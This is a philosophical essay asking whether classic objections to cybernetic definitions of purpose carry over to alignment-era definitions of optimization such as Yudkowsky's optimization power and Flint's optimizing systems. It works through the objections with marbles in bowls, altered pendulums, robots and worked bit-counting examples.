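# Which classic objections to cybernetic teleology carry over to modern definitions of optimization

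## Two families of definition and four objections

Teleology is the explanation of things by the ends they serve or seek, as when we say that a falcon dives to catch its prey or that a kidney works to keep the water content of the blood steady. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, took shape in the 1940s and extended this kind of explanation to machines. Target-seeking missiles, speed governors and thermostats also seemed to pursue ends, and engineers could explain every step of how they did it. A number of scientists and philosophers therefore tried to define having a goal without mentioning minds or intentions, using only a system's behaviour and the organization of its parts. Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, called this the system-property theory, and it is also known as the cybernetic theory. It flourished from 1943 to the 1970s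 and drew a steady stream of counterexamples, many of them about everyday things such as marbles and cats.

A similar project began around 2020 in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people want. Researchers there needed to say which physical systems count as optimizing, again without assuming a mind that does it. Their leading answer, a robustness-based definition, is that a system optimizes if it reliably reaches a small set of states despite interference. This is close enough to what the cyberneticians said about purpose that the old counterexamples may apply to it too, depending on how the definitions on each side are worded.

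### The 1943 classification

The classic family starts with *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), in which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed to classify the behaviour of any object by looking at it from outside. They take an object "relatively abstracted from its surroundings". Its input is any outside event that modifies it, its output is any change it produces in its surroundings, and its behaviour is any change it undergoes relative to those surroundings. They leave the object's inner structure to a different kind of inquiry, which they call functional.

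They first divide behaviour by where its energy comes from. In active behaviour, the object supplies the energy of its output. It may have stored that energy from an earlier input, but the input does not drive the output directly. In passive behaviour, the energy comes from the immediate input, as with a thrown object, or stays outside the object throughout, as with a bird soaring on the wind. However, *The Teleological Mechanism*, a restatement of the 1943 scheme for an alignment readership, points out that whether a plant is active or passive depends on where one draws its boundary. It is passive if one thinks of the sunlight that feeds it and active if one thinks of the energy it has stored.

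The next division splits active behaviour into purposeful and random. Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They define a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. On this reading, a torpedo's goal is contact with a ship, so both the torpedo and the ship are part of the goal.

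"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" says that purposeful behavior "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and it considers the objection that purpose is therefore only a matter of interpretation. It replies that someone who decides to drink from a glass selects the end, not a series of muscle contractions, and the movements follow. It concludes that purpose, at least in voluntary action, is a physiological fact. The paper then turns to machines. A roulette wheel is designed to be purposeless. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its movement is not directed toward any particular final condition. A gun can be used for a purpose, but it can also be fired at random. Of these examples, only a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful in its own right. These classifications are sensible, but they do not follow from the definition alone. The paper nearly concedes this when it calls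 the definition "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless" but keeps the concept of purpose because it is useful.

The third division, between behaviour with and without feedback, matters more to the argument. Engineers used "feedback" for any return of output as input, including the kind that amplifies a signal. Rosenblueth and colleagues mean only negative feedback, in which the object's current distance from its goal controls what it does next, and signals from the goal restrain outputs that would overshoot it. A snake striking at a frog lacks this feedback because the strike is over before any signal from the frog could correct it. A machine set up to hit a lamp also lacks it if the machine cannot detect light. They still classify both behaviours as purposeful. They reserve "teleological" for behaviour controlled by feedback, which they subdivide by whether the object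 predicts. An amoeba follows the source to which it reacts, while a cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse will be.

Feedback can also go wrong. A machine that homes on a moving light may overshoot, receive a stronger correction, overshoot further the other way, and keep swinging more widely until it misses the light altogether. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" compares this with patients who have damage to the cerebellum. When such a patient tries to bring a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. The paper clearly treats the patient as having a purpose and failing to achieve it.

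The stricter notion still needs an interpreter, because the final statement of the 1943 account defines teleological behaviour as behaviour controlled by the difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose". The account therefore needs a describer for two things: to separate the object from its surroundings and to interpret a final state as its goal.

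### Directive correlation, plasticity and persistence

Later members of the family tried to state the matter more exactly. In *Analytical Biology* (1950) Gerd Sommerhoff offered a formal relation, directive correlation, which has four parts. There is an earlier event or condition, which Sommerhoff called the coenetic variable because it influences two things in common. There is the system's response, and there is the condition of the surroundings at the time of the response; the earlier event affects both. Last comes an outcome that is to follow. Write c for the earlier condition, R(c) for the response it produces and E(c) for the state of the surroundings it produces. The response is directively correlated with the surroundings, with respect to the outcome, if c could have taken a range of different values such that:

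- a change in c within the range changes both R and E;
- each matched pair, R(c) with E(c), leads to the outcome;
- a mismatched pair, R for one value of c with E for another, does not.

Suppose a house loses 100 watts for every degree by which the inside is warmer than the outside, and the outcome is a room that stays at 20 degrees. At that room temperature, the house loses 1,000 watts when it is 10 degrees outside and 2,000 watts when it is 0. A heater wired to an outdoor thermometer matches the loss in both cases. The weather is the earlier condition, the heat loss is the state of the surroundings, and the heater's output is the response. If the heater gave only 1,000 watts on the 0-degree day, the room would cool. A heater that always gives 1,000 watts would also keep the room at 20 degrees on a 10-degree day, but there would be no directive correlation, because its response does not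 vary with the weather.

The example shows that Sommerhoff's relation depends on what the system would have done under other values of c, so a single success cannot establish it by itself. The heater never measures the room, so it has no feedback in the 1943 sense. Directive correlation therefore covers cases that the word "teleological" had excluded. The relation had some appeal for cyberneticians. W. Ross Ashby, the English psychiatrist who became one of the field's main theorists, worked on expressing it in terms of sets. Under *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)*, the index to Ashby's journal lists entries from 1958, alongside others on regulation and coordination, and a further reformulation from 1959.

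The British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite and, after him, Nagel built their accounts on two simpler notions, plasticity and persistence, which Tugby (2024) summarises in *The property of goal-directedness*. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by alternative causal paths. It is persistent with respect to the outcome if it compensates for disturbances, within a certain range, that would otherwise have prevented it. In the basic form of the theory, a system has a goal if and only if its behaviour is both plastic and persistent with respect to some outcome.

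A falcon hunting in a field meets both conditions, since it makes its way to the prey wherever it starts and changes its flight when the prey dodges. The human body's temperature regulation also meets them, since it maintains 37 degrees in different climates and compensates for a sudden chill. The second case matters because its outcome is a state the body maintains rather than an object it pursues, and the theory has to cover both. Nagel also required that the variables that compensate for one another be independent, a condition meant to exclude cases of mere equilibrium.

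These definitions avoid words like "goal" and "purpose" because the theorists wanted to reduce teleology to ordinary causes. For the same reason, they left out history and design. As Tugby explains, they regarded having a goal as a property of the system as it is now, so a device that came together by accident could have one. A designer's intention does not settle what the goal is either. Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked in 1950 that a weapon might have an organization directed at killing innocent people, contrary to its maker's wishes. These exclusions leave system-property theorists few ways to answer counterexamples. They cannot say that a cat intends to catch a mouse while a marble intends nothing, because that would bring back the notion the theory set out to explain.

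### Optimization power and optimizing systems

In alignment the discussion started from a number. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) to measure how strongly a process has optimized by asking how small a target it has hit. The measure needs a set S of possible outcomes, an ordering of them from worse to better by the preferences of the agent in question, and the outcome s* that in fact came about. One counts the outcomes that are at least as good as s*, divides by the number of all outcomes, and takes the negative logarithm to base 2:

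optimization power = −log₂ ( number of outcomes in S at least as good as s* ÷ number of outcomes in S )

Optimization power is measured in bits. Suppose a set of parts can go together in 1,024 ways, and only four of them are at least as good as the one somebody built. The fraction is 4/1,024, or 1/256, so the optimization power is 8 bits. Each halving of the fraction adds a bit. If the outcomes are not equally likely to arise on their own, the measure uses the probability of doing at least this well by chance instead of the fraction.

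The measure scores a single result. A random shuffle of the parts has a 1 in 256 chance of scoring 8 bits or more, and when it does, it gets the same score as a builder who would reach that result every time. Distinguishing the two requires other evidence. A later variant makes reliability part of the definition. *some problems with ordinal optimization frame* describes optimization as a process in which an update rule reliably sends each state of the world to one ranked higher in a preference ordering. It then questions how useful this is, since an ordering ranks states without measuring how much better one is than another. Both versions require the ordering to be specified first. Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, challenged definitions of this kind with the example of a bottle cap.

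Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) drops the preference ordering but keeps the reliability. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve toward a set of configurations, the target configuration set, from any configuration in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and that still does so when something perturbs it along the way. The person describing the system specifies the full set of possible configurations, called the configuration space.

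Flint's first example is a short computer program that finds the square root of two using the function y = (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is the square root of two and positive nearby. The program stores a guess, starting with 1.0, computes the function's slope there, 4x(x² − 2), moves the guess slightly downhill, and repeats. If each move is a twentieth of the slope, the guess runs 1.0, 1.2, 1.334, 1.393, 1.410, and approaches 1.41421.

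Now suppose someone uses a debugger to overwrite the guess with 2.0 while the program is running. The slope there is 16, so the next step subtracts 0.8 and brings the guess back to 1.2. From there it climbs to the same answer as before, after a few extra steps. Flint finds this remarkable, with some reason, because in most programs, changing a variable in the middle of a loop that depends on it causes a crash or a wrong answer.

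Flint gives the basin of attraction as every number the computer can represent, which is too large for this function. The negative square root of two is also a minimum, and a guess of −1 converges to it. At exactly 0 the slope is zero, so the guess never moves. With the step size above, a guess of 10 jumps to −186 and then diverges. These cases don't undermine the definition, which allows a basin to have an edge, but they show that anyone applying it has to work out where the edge lies and decide whether the negative root belongs to the target set.

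Flint finds the same pattern on a larger scale in an imagined building crew shut in a chamber with materials, food, a blueprint and a reason to build. Left alone, the contents of the chamber evolve toward a configuration that includes a house. If somebody takes down a wall, the crew rebuilds it. Flint insists that the system is everything in the chamber, crew and bricks together. This is the largest departure from Yudkowsky, whose measure presupposes an agent with preferences. Flint also counts a growing tree as an optimizing system, though one cannot divide it into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized.

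Flint grades optimizing systems in three ways. Robustness is how many dimensions one can disturb a system along, and how far, before it stops tending toward its target set. Duality is the degree to which one can separate an engine of optimization from the object it optimizes. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target set while it remains an optimizing system. A robot that carries a vase to a certain spot is highly retargetable, because changing a few memory cells would make it take the vase elsewhere. A tree is less retargetable, because one would have to edit the genes in all its cells at once to change the shape of its leaves.

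Flint says that the new concept is very close to that of a dynamical system with one or more attractors. Dynamical systems theory studies states that change over time by fixed rules, and an attractor is a set of states toward which a system tends from a range of starting points. Flint compares the concept with Yudkowsky's work and with recent work on AI agents and services. The comparison with cybernetics came from a reader, who commented that the essay recalled the 1950s, when people inspired by Wiener tried to make "purposeful behavior" operational as robust convergence to a goal state. The essay has had a considerable following in alignment, and dozens of later posts and comments, at least up to 2024, link to it.

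### The objections and the test

Four objections to the system-property theory concern us here.

1. The equilibrium problem: things that merely settle to rest, such as a marble in a bowl, reach one state from many starting points and go back to it after a push, and so pass the tests for having a goal.
2. The problem of failure: behaviour can have a goal that is absent, impossible or never reached, and a definition in terms of success has no means of identifying it.
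3. Too many goals: one and the same stretch of behaviour fits many different goals, and the definition does not select among them.
4. The observer's choice: whether a system has a goal, and which goal, changes with the boundary, the variables and the outcome that somebody picks in describing it.

The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised the second and third of these objections against Braithwaite in 1963. Tugby treats the two as connected, because the problem of competing goals arises once a theorist stops requiring that the behaviour reach its goal.

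To put an old case to a new definition one has to translate it, and the terms do not line up perfectly.

| System-property theory | Nearest term in Flint's definition | Where they part |
|---|---|---|
| Goal or outcome | Target configuration set | In 1943 a goal is a relation between the object and something else; a target set consists of states of the whole system |
| Plasticity | Basin of attraction larger than the target set | Plasticity can also rest on alternative routes, which Flint does not require |
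| Persistence | The same tendency after a perturbation | Persistence requires the system to make compensating changes |
| Object and surroundings | One closed system | Flint includes the surroundings in the system |

The third row matters most. A reviewer commenting on *The ground of optimization* objected that Flint's clause about perturbations is redundant, because a perturbation that leaves the system inside its basin only moves it to another point from which it already tends to the target. The objection is right as long as perturbations change only the system's state and not the rules by which the state changes. In that case Flint's definition has one requirement where Braithwaite and Nagel had two, so a counterexample that satisfies the first requirement is not excluded by a second.

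An objection carries over if the modern definition misclassifies the same physical case in the same way, once we translate the case into the definition's terms. A repair transfers if we can state it in those terms and it excludes the troublesome case, such as the marble, without excluding the clear optimizers. For clear optimizers, we can take the target-seeking torpedo and the regulation of body temperature from the older literature, and the square-root program and the building crew from Flint.

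Whether a definition classifies a system wrongly depends on what the definition is for, and the two families had different aims. The cyberneticians wanted to separate purposeful systems from everything else, so for them it was an error to credit a marble with a goal. Flint wants to pick out systems that deserve attention because they could reshape the world, and can accept some odd cases. If a modern author accepts a classification that the older critics thought absurd, the objection carries over only to the extent that accepting it makes the definition less useful for its intended purpose.

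Flint's definition agrees with the 1943 account about the torpedo but can disagree about the clock. For the torpedo, let the configurations be the positions and headings of torpedo and ship, together with the state of the torpedo's motor and electronics. The target set is contact, and the basin is every arrangement in which the ship is within range and the torpedo works. If the torpedo is knocked off its heading, it turns back toward the ship, so it has a goal for Rosenblueth and colleagues and forms an optimizing system for Flint. The clock has no goal in the 1943 account. Described by the position of its hands, it isn't an optimizing system either, because if someone pushes the minute hand ten minutes forward, the clock stays ten minutes fast. But a pendulum clock described by the width of its swing is an optimizing system. If someone nudges the pendulum, the swing soon returns to its usual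 width, because the clockwork gives it a fixed push at each beat.

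## A marble in a bowl

A marble in a bowl has no mechanism like the one that restores a pendulum clock's swing, yet it ends up at the bottom wherever in the bowl it is released. Philosophers adopted it as a standard case of the equilibrium problem, and Flint's list of optimizing systems includes a similar example, a ball in a valley.

### How the marble passes both tests

*Goal-directed systems and the good* (Bedau, 1992) restates plasticity and persistence in terms of deflecting forces, which move a system away from its supposed goal state, and restoring forces, which move it back. Plasticity means that the restoring forces can come in various strengths and from various directions, and persistence means that, within limits, they eventually balance the deflecting forces. Bedau's example of a system that really has a goal is the one that keeps a mammal's blood at about 90% water. The kidneys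 remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. When the animal drinks or sweats, both rates change until the level is back near 90%.

The marble's supposed goal is to rest at the bottom of the bowl. Where the wall rises one centimetre in ten, the pull toward the centre is about a tenth of the marble's weight. Higher up, where the wall rises one in five, the pull is about a fifth, and on the opposite side of the bowl it points the other way. With the help of friction, this varying force brings the marble to rest at the bottom from every starting point, which makes the marble plastic. The marble is also persistent. If someone blows on it steadily, it climbs the wall until the pull equals the push, and it rolls back when the blowing stops. A strong enough breath would send it over the rim, but the definition allows for limits, which kidneys also have.

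Plasticity and persistence concern only what happens after a disturbance, not where the energy comes from, so they don't exclude the marble on the grounds that gravity simply pulls it and the marble does nothing to compensate. The 1943 account could exclude it on those grounds, because it would class the marble's rolling as passive. *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2022) has a similar restriction, since it requires a goal to be an attractor far from equilibrium.

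In *The ground of optimization*, Flint goes through the same steps for the ball in a valley. The configuration space covers the valley and the ball. The basin of attraction is every position in the valley, and the target configuration set is the bottom, or several low points if the valley has more than one. If somebody changes the ball's position or velocity while it is rolling, it still ends up in the target set. Other changes, such as reshaping the ball into a cube, prevent this, but the ball still meets every clause of the definition because the definition doesn't require robustness along every dimension.

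### Nagel's worry and the appeal to human interest

Nagel pointed out in 1977 that the problem isn't limited to marbles. Hot coffee cools to room temperature, and a stretched spring returns to its original length. If restoring an equilibrium were enough for having a goal, he wrote in a passage that Bedau quotes, the label would fit "well nigh all processes". The concept "would not be differentiating, and would therefore be superfluous". The theory was supposed to explain how a woodpecker hunting for grubs differs from a pendulum coming to rest, and a definition that covers both doesn't explain the difference.

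Bedau adds that the tests would assign the wrong goals to faulty systems. Suppose a thermostat set to 20 degrees has a bad sensor and holds the room at 26, whatever the weather. The room is plastic and persistent with respect to 26 degrees, so by these tests 26 would be the goal and the thermostat would be working perfectly.

A defender of the theory might say that a plastic and persistent system has a goal only if people take an interest in the state to which it returns. Bedau has three replies. The suggestion makes the existence of goals depend on the existence of humans, so no animal could have hunted for anything before there were people. It also leaves out most goals, since nobody cares about the goals of undiscovered forms of life. And somebody could care a great deal whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl without giving the marble a goal.

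The defender can answer the first two replies by requiring only that the state would interest people if they knew of it. The third reply, the one about the marble, is harder to answer, but it depends on our being sure that the marble has no goal.

In recent work on AI, usefulness has replaced interest as the test for attributing goals. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) points out that one can view a rock as having the goal of rolling down a hill, so we need a further principle to pick out the meaningful attributions. A common candidate, going back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is how useful it is to explain the system in terms of goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that attributing it to a system only indicates how well a formal model fits that system.

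Bedau's replies have less force against these views. A model can fit an undiscovered microbe even if nobody has built the model, and caring about a marble doesn't make a model of its goals fit any better. A test of usefulness also implies that the marble isn't goal-directed, as Nagel wanted. The alignment essay *Goal-directedness* observes that saying a ball "wants" to accelerate toward the ground is about as simple as describing its fall, so talk of goals gains us nothing.

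The drawback is that whether a system has a goal now depends on what other explanations are available. Nagel partly accepted this. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, quotes him as saying in 1961 that earlier physics had regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed. Nagel left open whether the distinction between goal-directed and other processes always has an objective basis. He later wrote that before Newton the swing of a pendulum might well have counted as goal-directed.

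Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, follows the biologist Daniel McShea in drawing a different conclusion. If someone discovered a law that predicted almost perfectly how microbes find food, the microbes would seem less mysterious, but they would behave exactly as before, so their behaviour would be no less goal-directed. If this is right, Newton's laws didn't make the pendulum any less goal-directed either. Babcock holds that simple equilibrium systems do have goals, to a very small degree.

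### Accepting the marble and grading it

Babcock calls the ball in a bowl teleological, "but just barely". On Babcock's account, the more a system can stray from its path toward an end and still return, the more teleological it is. A rock in free fall has almost no room to stray, so it ranks below the ball, while a torpedo ranks well above it.

Flint takes a similar view of optimization. If nothing is in the way, a ball alone in a valley ends in the same state as a ball accompanied by an intelligent robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom. If somebody puts a barrier across the slope, the ball alone gets stuck, but the robot lifts its ball over. The system with the robot survives more kinds of perturbation, and many possible systems lie between the two. Flint concludes that optimizing systems differ from others along "a continuous gradient of increasing robustness to perturbations".

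In the discussion of the essay, Flint suggested measuring the degree of optimization by comparing the size of the target set with that of the basin. In bits, this is log₂(basin ÷ target), which resembles Yudkowsky's measure but doesn't require a preference ordering. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) describes a similar case, in which a football that could have been anywhere in the stadium ends up in the goal. The number of possible states and the entropy both fall.

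Suppose a bowl is divided into 1,024 cells and the lowest one is the target. A marble rolls there from every cell, so it scores log₂(1,024 ÷ 1) = 10 bits. Adding a robot that can carry the marble doesn't change the score. Now suppose a wall, a trench and a band of glue may each be present or absent around the target. Any one of them stops the marble, but the robot can carry it across all three.

A configuration now consists of the marble's cell and the obstacles present, which makes 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 configurations. In eight of them the marble is in the target cell. With the robot, every configuration leads to the target set, so the score is log₂(8,192 ÷ 8) = 10 bits. Without the robot, the marble reaches the target cell from all 1,024 cells if there are no obstacles, but in each of the other seven obstacle arrangements it has to start there. Its basin therefore contains 1,024 + 7 = 1,031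 configurations, and its score is log₂(1,031 ÷ 8), or about 7 bits.

| Possible obstacles | Configurations | Target set | Basin, marble alone | Score, marble alone | Score, with robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| 1 | 2,048 | 2 | 1,025 | 9 bits | 10 bits |
| 2 | 4,096 | 4 | 1,027 | 8 bits | 10 bits |
| 3 | 8,192 | 8 | 1,031 | 7 bits | 10 bits |

Each new kind of obstacle lowers the marble's score by about one bit and leaves the robot's unchanged. Some equilibrium processes score close to zero on the same measure. Flint considers the universe as it approaches thermal equilibrium. Nearly all of its possible configurations are already at or near equilibrium, so the target set fills almost the whole basin, and the universe is at best an extremely weak optimizing system.

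Flint also accepts some consequences that would have troubled Nagel. A reader, crediting the example to Ramana Kumar, asked whether adding a big black hole to the middle of a galaxy makes the galaxy a system that optimizes for a really big black hole. Flint agreed that it does, and said a large planet close to some smaller ones would also qualify if their mass eventually collapsed into it. Flint compared these cases to a ball rolling down a hill, and conceded that the definition is not yet a very good definition of agency, because a black hole doesn't seem alive or respond in any meaningful way to obstacles.

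Dovetail, a research group on the theory of agents, takes the same position in *Defining optimization*. It grants that very simple systems with attractors "do not seem to be paragons of optimization", because people are interested in optimization as something unusual or impressive, but chooses to "bite this bullet" and count attractors as optimizers, with agents as the more interesting class. *A Matter of Time* (2026) also keeps agency separate, arguing that a system can compensate for perturbations and return to an attractor without an inner organization that anticipates anything.

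We therefore need the definition of an agent to make many of the distinctions that Nagel expected from the definition of a goal. A reviewer of Flint's essay thought these distinctions were essential for AI safety, because identifying the danger by optimization alone would group AI with pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions. The reviewer proposed adding a learning requirement, that an agent can steer toward an outcome without knowing in advance what kind of world it is in.

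### Deep bowls and fragile robots

Grading answers Nagel's complaint that the concept would be superfluous. Every physical object has a temperature, and the concept is still useful because objects differ in it. However, Nagel was asking whether a system has a goal, and a degree of robustness doesn't settle that. With a threshold of 8 bits, for example, the marble would pass with one possible obstacle and fail with three, and nothing in the definition favours 8 over 6. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, openly change the question, postponing the search for necessary and sufficient conditions and taking an empirical approach.

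The changed question is not a problem for Flint, since the aim was to find systems that could reshape the world. But the grades then have to rank such systems above marbles, and it is not clear that they do. Robustness depends on both the number of dimensions and the size of the perturbations, and Flint gives no rule for weighing one against the other. A deeper bowl absorbs larger perturbations. Ignoring friction and spin, a marble needs a speed of about 10 metres per second to escape from a bowl 5 metres deep, and about 100 metres per second to escape from one 500 metres deep.

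A marble scores more bits in a wider bowl. A smooth bowl 370 metres across has about 2³⁰ cells of one square centimetre, so a marble in it scores 30 bits, or 27 with the three possible obstacles. The robot in the small bowl scores 10, but a fairer test would put it in the large bowl, where it would score 30. Using the same bowl works for comparing a marble with the same marble plus a robot, but not for ranking a robot against a galaxy, because they have no configuration space in common.

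The robot also adds ways for the system to fail, as Flint acknowledges. Flipping a single bit in its memory might disable it, and reversing a sign might make it carry the marble to the highest point. The calculation above ignored these failures. Suppose that the robot's memory has ten critical bits, that only one of the 1,024 possible settings works, and that with any other setting the robot stands idle and leaves the marble to gravity. The target set now has 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 configurations. The basin has 8,192 with a working robot and 1,023 × 1,031 with an idle one, or 1,062,905 in all. The score is about 7.02 bits, against 7.01 for the marble alone, so the robot's three-bit advantage almost disappears. If as few as seven of the faulty settings made the robot carry the marble away, the system would score lower with the robot than without it.

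Another reader of Flint's essay used a metal bar to raise the problem. The bar's temperature evens out from almost any starting distribution. The bar still conducts heat after a tiny piece is removed, whereas removing a tiny piece of an AI's computer could disable the AI completely. Yet the reader considered a competent AI agent a much more interesting optimizer than the bar.

Some experimental evidence suggests that robustness is not a single quantity. In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) studied four moving patterns in Lenia, a simulated grid whose cells all change by the same rule, and treated each pattern as an attractor. In one test they placed a small blind patch, from which no information reached the surrounding cells, at each point of a pattern's body. In another they released the patterns into ten environments with larger blind regions.

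Small patches at the front and in the core killed a pattern called O2u. They never killed another pattern, K6s, outright, though some made it explode or turn into something else. Yet O2u survived longest on average in the ten environments and was the best at turning away from blind regions. Cool and colleagues also found that the patterns changed direction sharply only during long, distorted recoveries, often close to the limit of survival. In these patterns, the ability to steer went together with fragility, much as it does in the robot.

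McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, agree that the ball in a bowl is goal-directed to some degree. Instead of grading systems by robustness, they rank them by how many levels of structure are nested inside one another and how many kinds of parts there are. The ball has one level, a solid object in a gravitational field. A dung beetle that steers by the Milky Way has many, so it outranks the ball however deep the bowl is. This order seems right, but it depends on the beetle's inner structure, which purely behavioural definitions set aside. It also needs a separate argument that more nesting means more goal-directedness.

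For the robot to rank higher again, a robustness measure would have to count perturbations to the ball and the valley but ignore those to the robot. But one of Flint's readers pointed out that measuring perturbations in an interesting way requires knowing beforehand which part of the system does the optimizing. Flint's definition was meant to avoid that assumption. A system like the tree has no such part, so there would be no basis for deciding which perturbations to ignore.

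## Altered pendulums and the search for an extra condition

Authors who grade systems can give the marble the lowest grade. Nagel wanted to exclude it altogether, and some readers of Flint agree. *Robust Constraint*, an unfinished essay on how to define optimization, calls Flint's definition "way too lenient" because it covers a ball that rolls downhill and settles. Anyone who takes this view needs a further condition that kidneys and torpedoes meet but marbles and pendulums fail. Nagel proposed one, and Bedau tested it on a series of altered pendulums, which are also a good test for the conditions that Flint and his readers have discussed.

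### Nagel's independent variables

Nagel required that independent, or "orthogonal", variables govern the behaviour of a goal-directed system. Variables are independent if, within certain limits, each can have any value at a given moment, whatever values the others have then. Bedau traces the requirement to Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology*. Sommerhoff would need something like it because directive correlation requires that the outcome would not occur if the response to one condition were paired with the surroundings that belong to another. This has no content unless such mismatched pairs are possible.

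A pendulum and a mammal's kidneys illustrate the contrast Nagel had in mind. If the pendulum's bob, the weight at the end of the string, hangs 10 degrees to the left, gravity pulls it back with a force of about 17% of its weight, and no other pull is possible at that angle. But if a mammal's blood is 92% water, the laws of nature allow its kidneys to work at any rate, and they work faster because of how the animal is built.

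Suppes (1980), in *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*, lists independence as Nagel's third requirement, after plasticity and persistence, and notes that it applies only over the normal range of the variables. Suppes (2012) explains that Nagel counts variables as independent if no known law of nature connects them. This makes independence relative to the current state of science, and Nagel accepted that consequence.

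Nagel did not make clear which variables have to be independent. Bedau considers six readings and rejects each of them.

### More variables and more forces

On the most straightforward reading, at least two independent variables must govern the system. Bedau accepts that this requirement excludes the marble and the simple pendulum. But suppose the pendulum's bob hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature of the air. The temperature can't be worked out from the strength of gravity, so two independent variables govern this pendulum. Or suppose a pendulum hangs from a drifting balloon. The balloon's height depends on the air pressure, and gravity weakens by about 0.03% for each kilometre it rises. Both pendulums return to rest below their support after a push, and neither seems any more goal-directed than an ordinary one.

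The condition excludes only idealised systems. Most real pendulums have some feature that varies independently of gravity, such as mass, length or air resistance. So does a marble that slowly wears away, or one in a bowl floating on a pond.

In the rubber and balloon pendulums, only gravity brings the bob back. A definition could therefore exclude them by requiring two independent restoring forces, which the blood-water system has in the kidneys and the muscles. Bedau's counterexample is a steel bob that swings above a magnet. Gravity and magnetism both pull the bob toward its lowest point, but adding a magnet doesn't give a pendulum a goal. The requirement also seems too strict, although Bedau doesn't say so, because it would exclude Flint's square-root program, in which only the step down the slope corrects the guess.

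Perhaps the magnetic pendulum falls short because gravity and the magnet don't work together. Requiring restoring forces to be independent but coordinated would exclude all three altered pendulums, but it would also exclude the kidneys and muscles. They respond only to the concentration of water in the blood, not to each other, so they are no more coordinated than gravity and the magnet. Bedau adds that some complex equilibrium systems would still meet this requirement, but leaves the argument for this to another paper.

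### The governor and the shattered bowl

The condition could instead require the forces that restore a system to be independent of the forces that deflect it. Every pendulum fails this condition, because its restoring force balances whatever deflects it, and healthy kidneys fail it too. Persistence means that restoring forces come to balance deflecting ones, so this version of the condition contradicts the persistence requirement it was supposed to supplement.

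The philosopher Andrew Woodfield had criticised Nagel's earlier position, and Nagel replied by making an exception for any balance that the system itself brings about. The example was the Watt governor of a steam engine, a pair of weights on hinged arms that the engine spins. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. If nobody has connected the governor to the engine, the known laws of nature allow any spread of the arms at any engine speed. The balance comes from how someone put the machine together. Nagel added that if the laws of nature included this relation between governor and engine, the system would no longer count as goal-directed.

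Bedau applies the same reasoning to a marble in a bowl. If someone shatters the bowl or slices off its sides, no force brings the marble back after a push. The balance depended on the bowl's structure as well as on gravity, so the marble passes for the same reason as the governor.

A defender of Nagel could reply that a disconnected governor still has arms that can spread to any width, whereas a shattered bowl has no restoring force left to vary. We could then require that both variables still exist after the dismantling and can then take any combination of values. This stricter version, which Bedau doesn't discuss, excludes the marble and the pendulums. However, it admits two water tanks joined by a pipe, which are as clear a case of mere equilibrium as Nagel's cooling coffee. If someone pours water into one tank, the level in the other rises until the two are equal. Without the pipe, any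 pair of levels is possible.

The last of the six readings, which Bedau draws from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, requires that the causal connection between deflecting and restoring variables not be simple and direct. This plausibly excludes the marble but still includes the kidneys, guided missiles and woodpeckers. Bedau responds with another pendulum. In a gravity-free chamber, a steel bob hangs by a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet, and the whole pendulum hangs from the bob of a second one. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the temperature in the chamber depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The causal connections are now very indirect, but the apparatus is still a pendulum.

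Bedau concludes that complexity is the wrong place to look, and that what equilibrium systems lack is value. The examples don't fully support the first half of this. They show that adding parts at random doesn't create a goal, but some additions do seem to matter. For small swings, a pendulum one metre long follows roughly the rule

angular acceleration = −9.8 × angle − c × angular speed

where the angle is in radians and c depends on friction. Now take a rod that turns on a vertical axle, so that gravity has no effect on its motion. Give it an angle sensor and a motor that pushes it according to the same rule. The rod moves exactly as the pendulum does, but it is a servomechanism, the sort of machine that Rosenblueth and colleagues called teleological because signals about its distance from the goal control it.

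The rod and the pendulum move in the same way, so if only the rod has a goal, the difference must lie in its sensor and motor, which a purely behavioural definition ignores. Bedau says in a note that analogous conclusions apply to theories based on negative feedback, but none of the six readings is a theory of that kind. One can also deny that the rod has a goal. *Defining optimization* remarks that people tend to feel they know optimization when they see it, and the whole series of pendulum examples relies on a similar confidence about goals.

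### Independence in a configuration space

Flint's definition uses configurations and how they evolve, so Nagel's condition, which is about deflecting and restoring forces, needs some restating. Its demand for two independent variables then rules out almost nothing. Even the simple pendulum now meets it, because a pendulum's configuration includes its angle and its speed, and any angle can go with any speed at a given moment.

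The stricter version of the governor condition translates better. It requires that whatever does the restoring have its own dimension in the configuration space. One can change the rate at which a kidney works without changing the concentration of the blood at that moment, but one can't change gravity's pull on a given pendulum without moving the bob. The two tanks still meet the condition, since each water level has its own dimension. A critic might say that the pendulum meets it too, because its speed has a separate dimension and the bob gets back to the bottom by moving, but that depends on whether one takes the speed, rather than gravity, to be doing the restoring.

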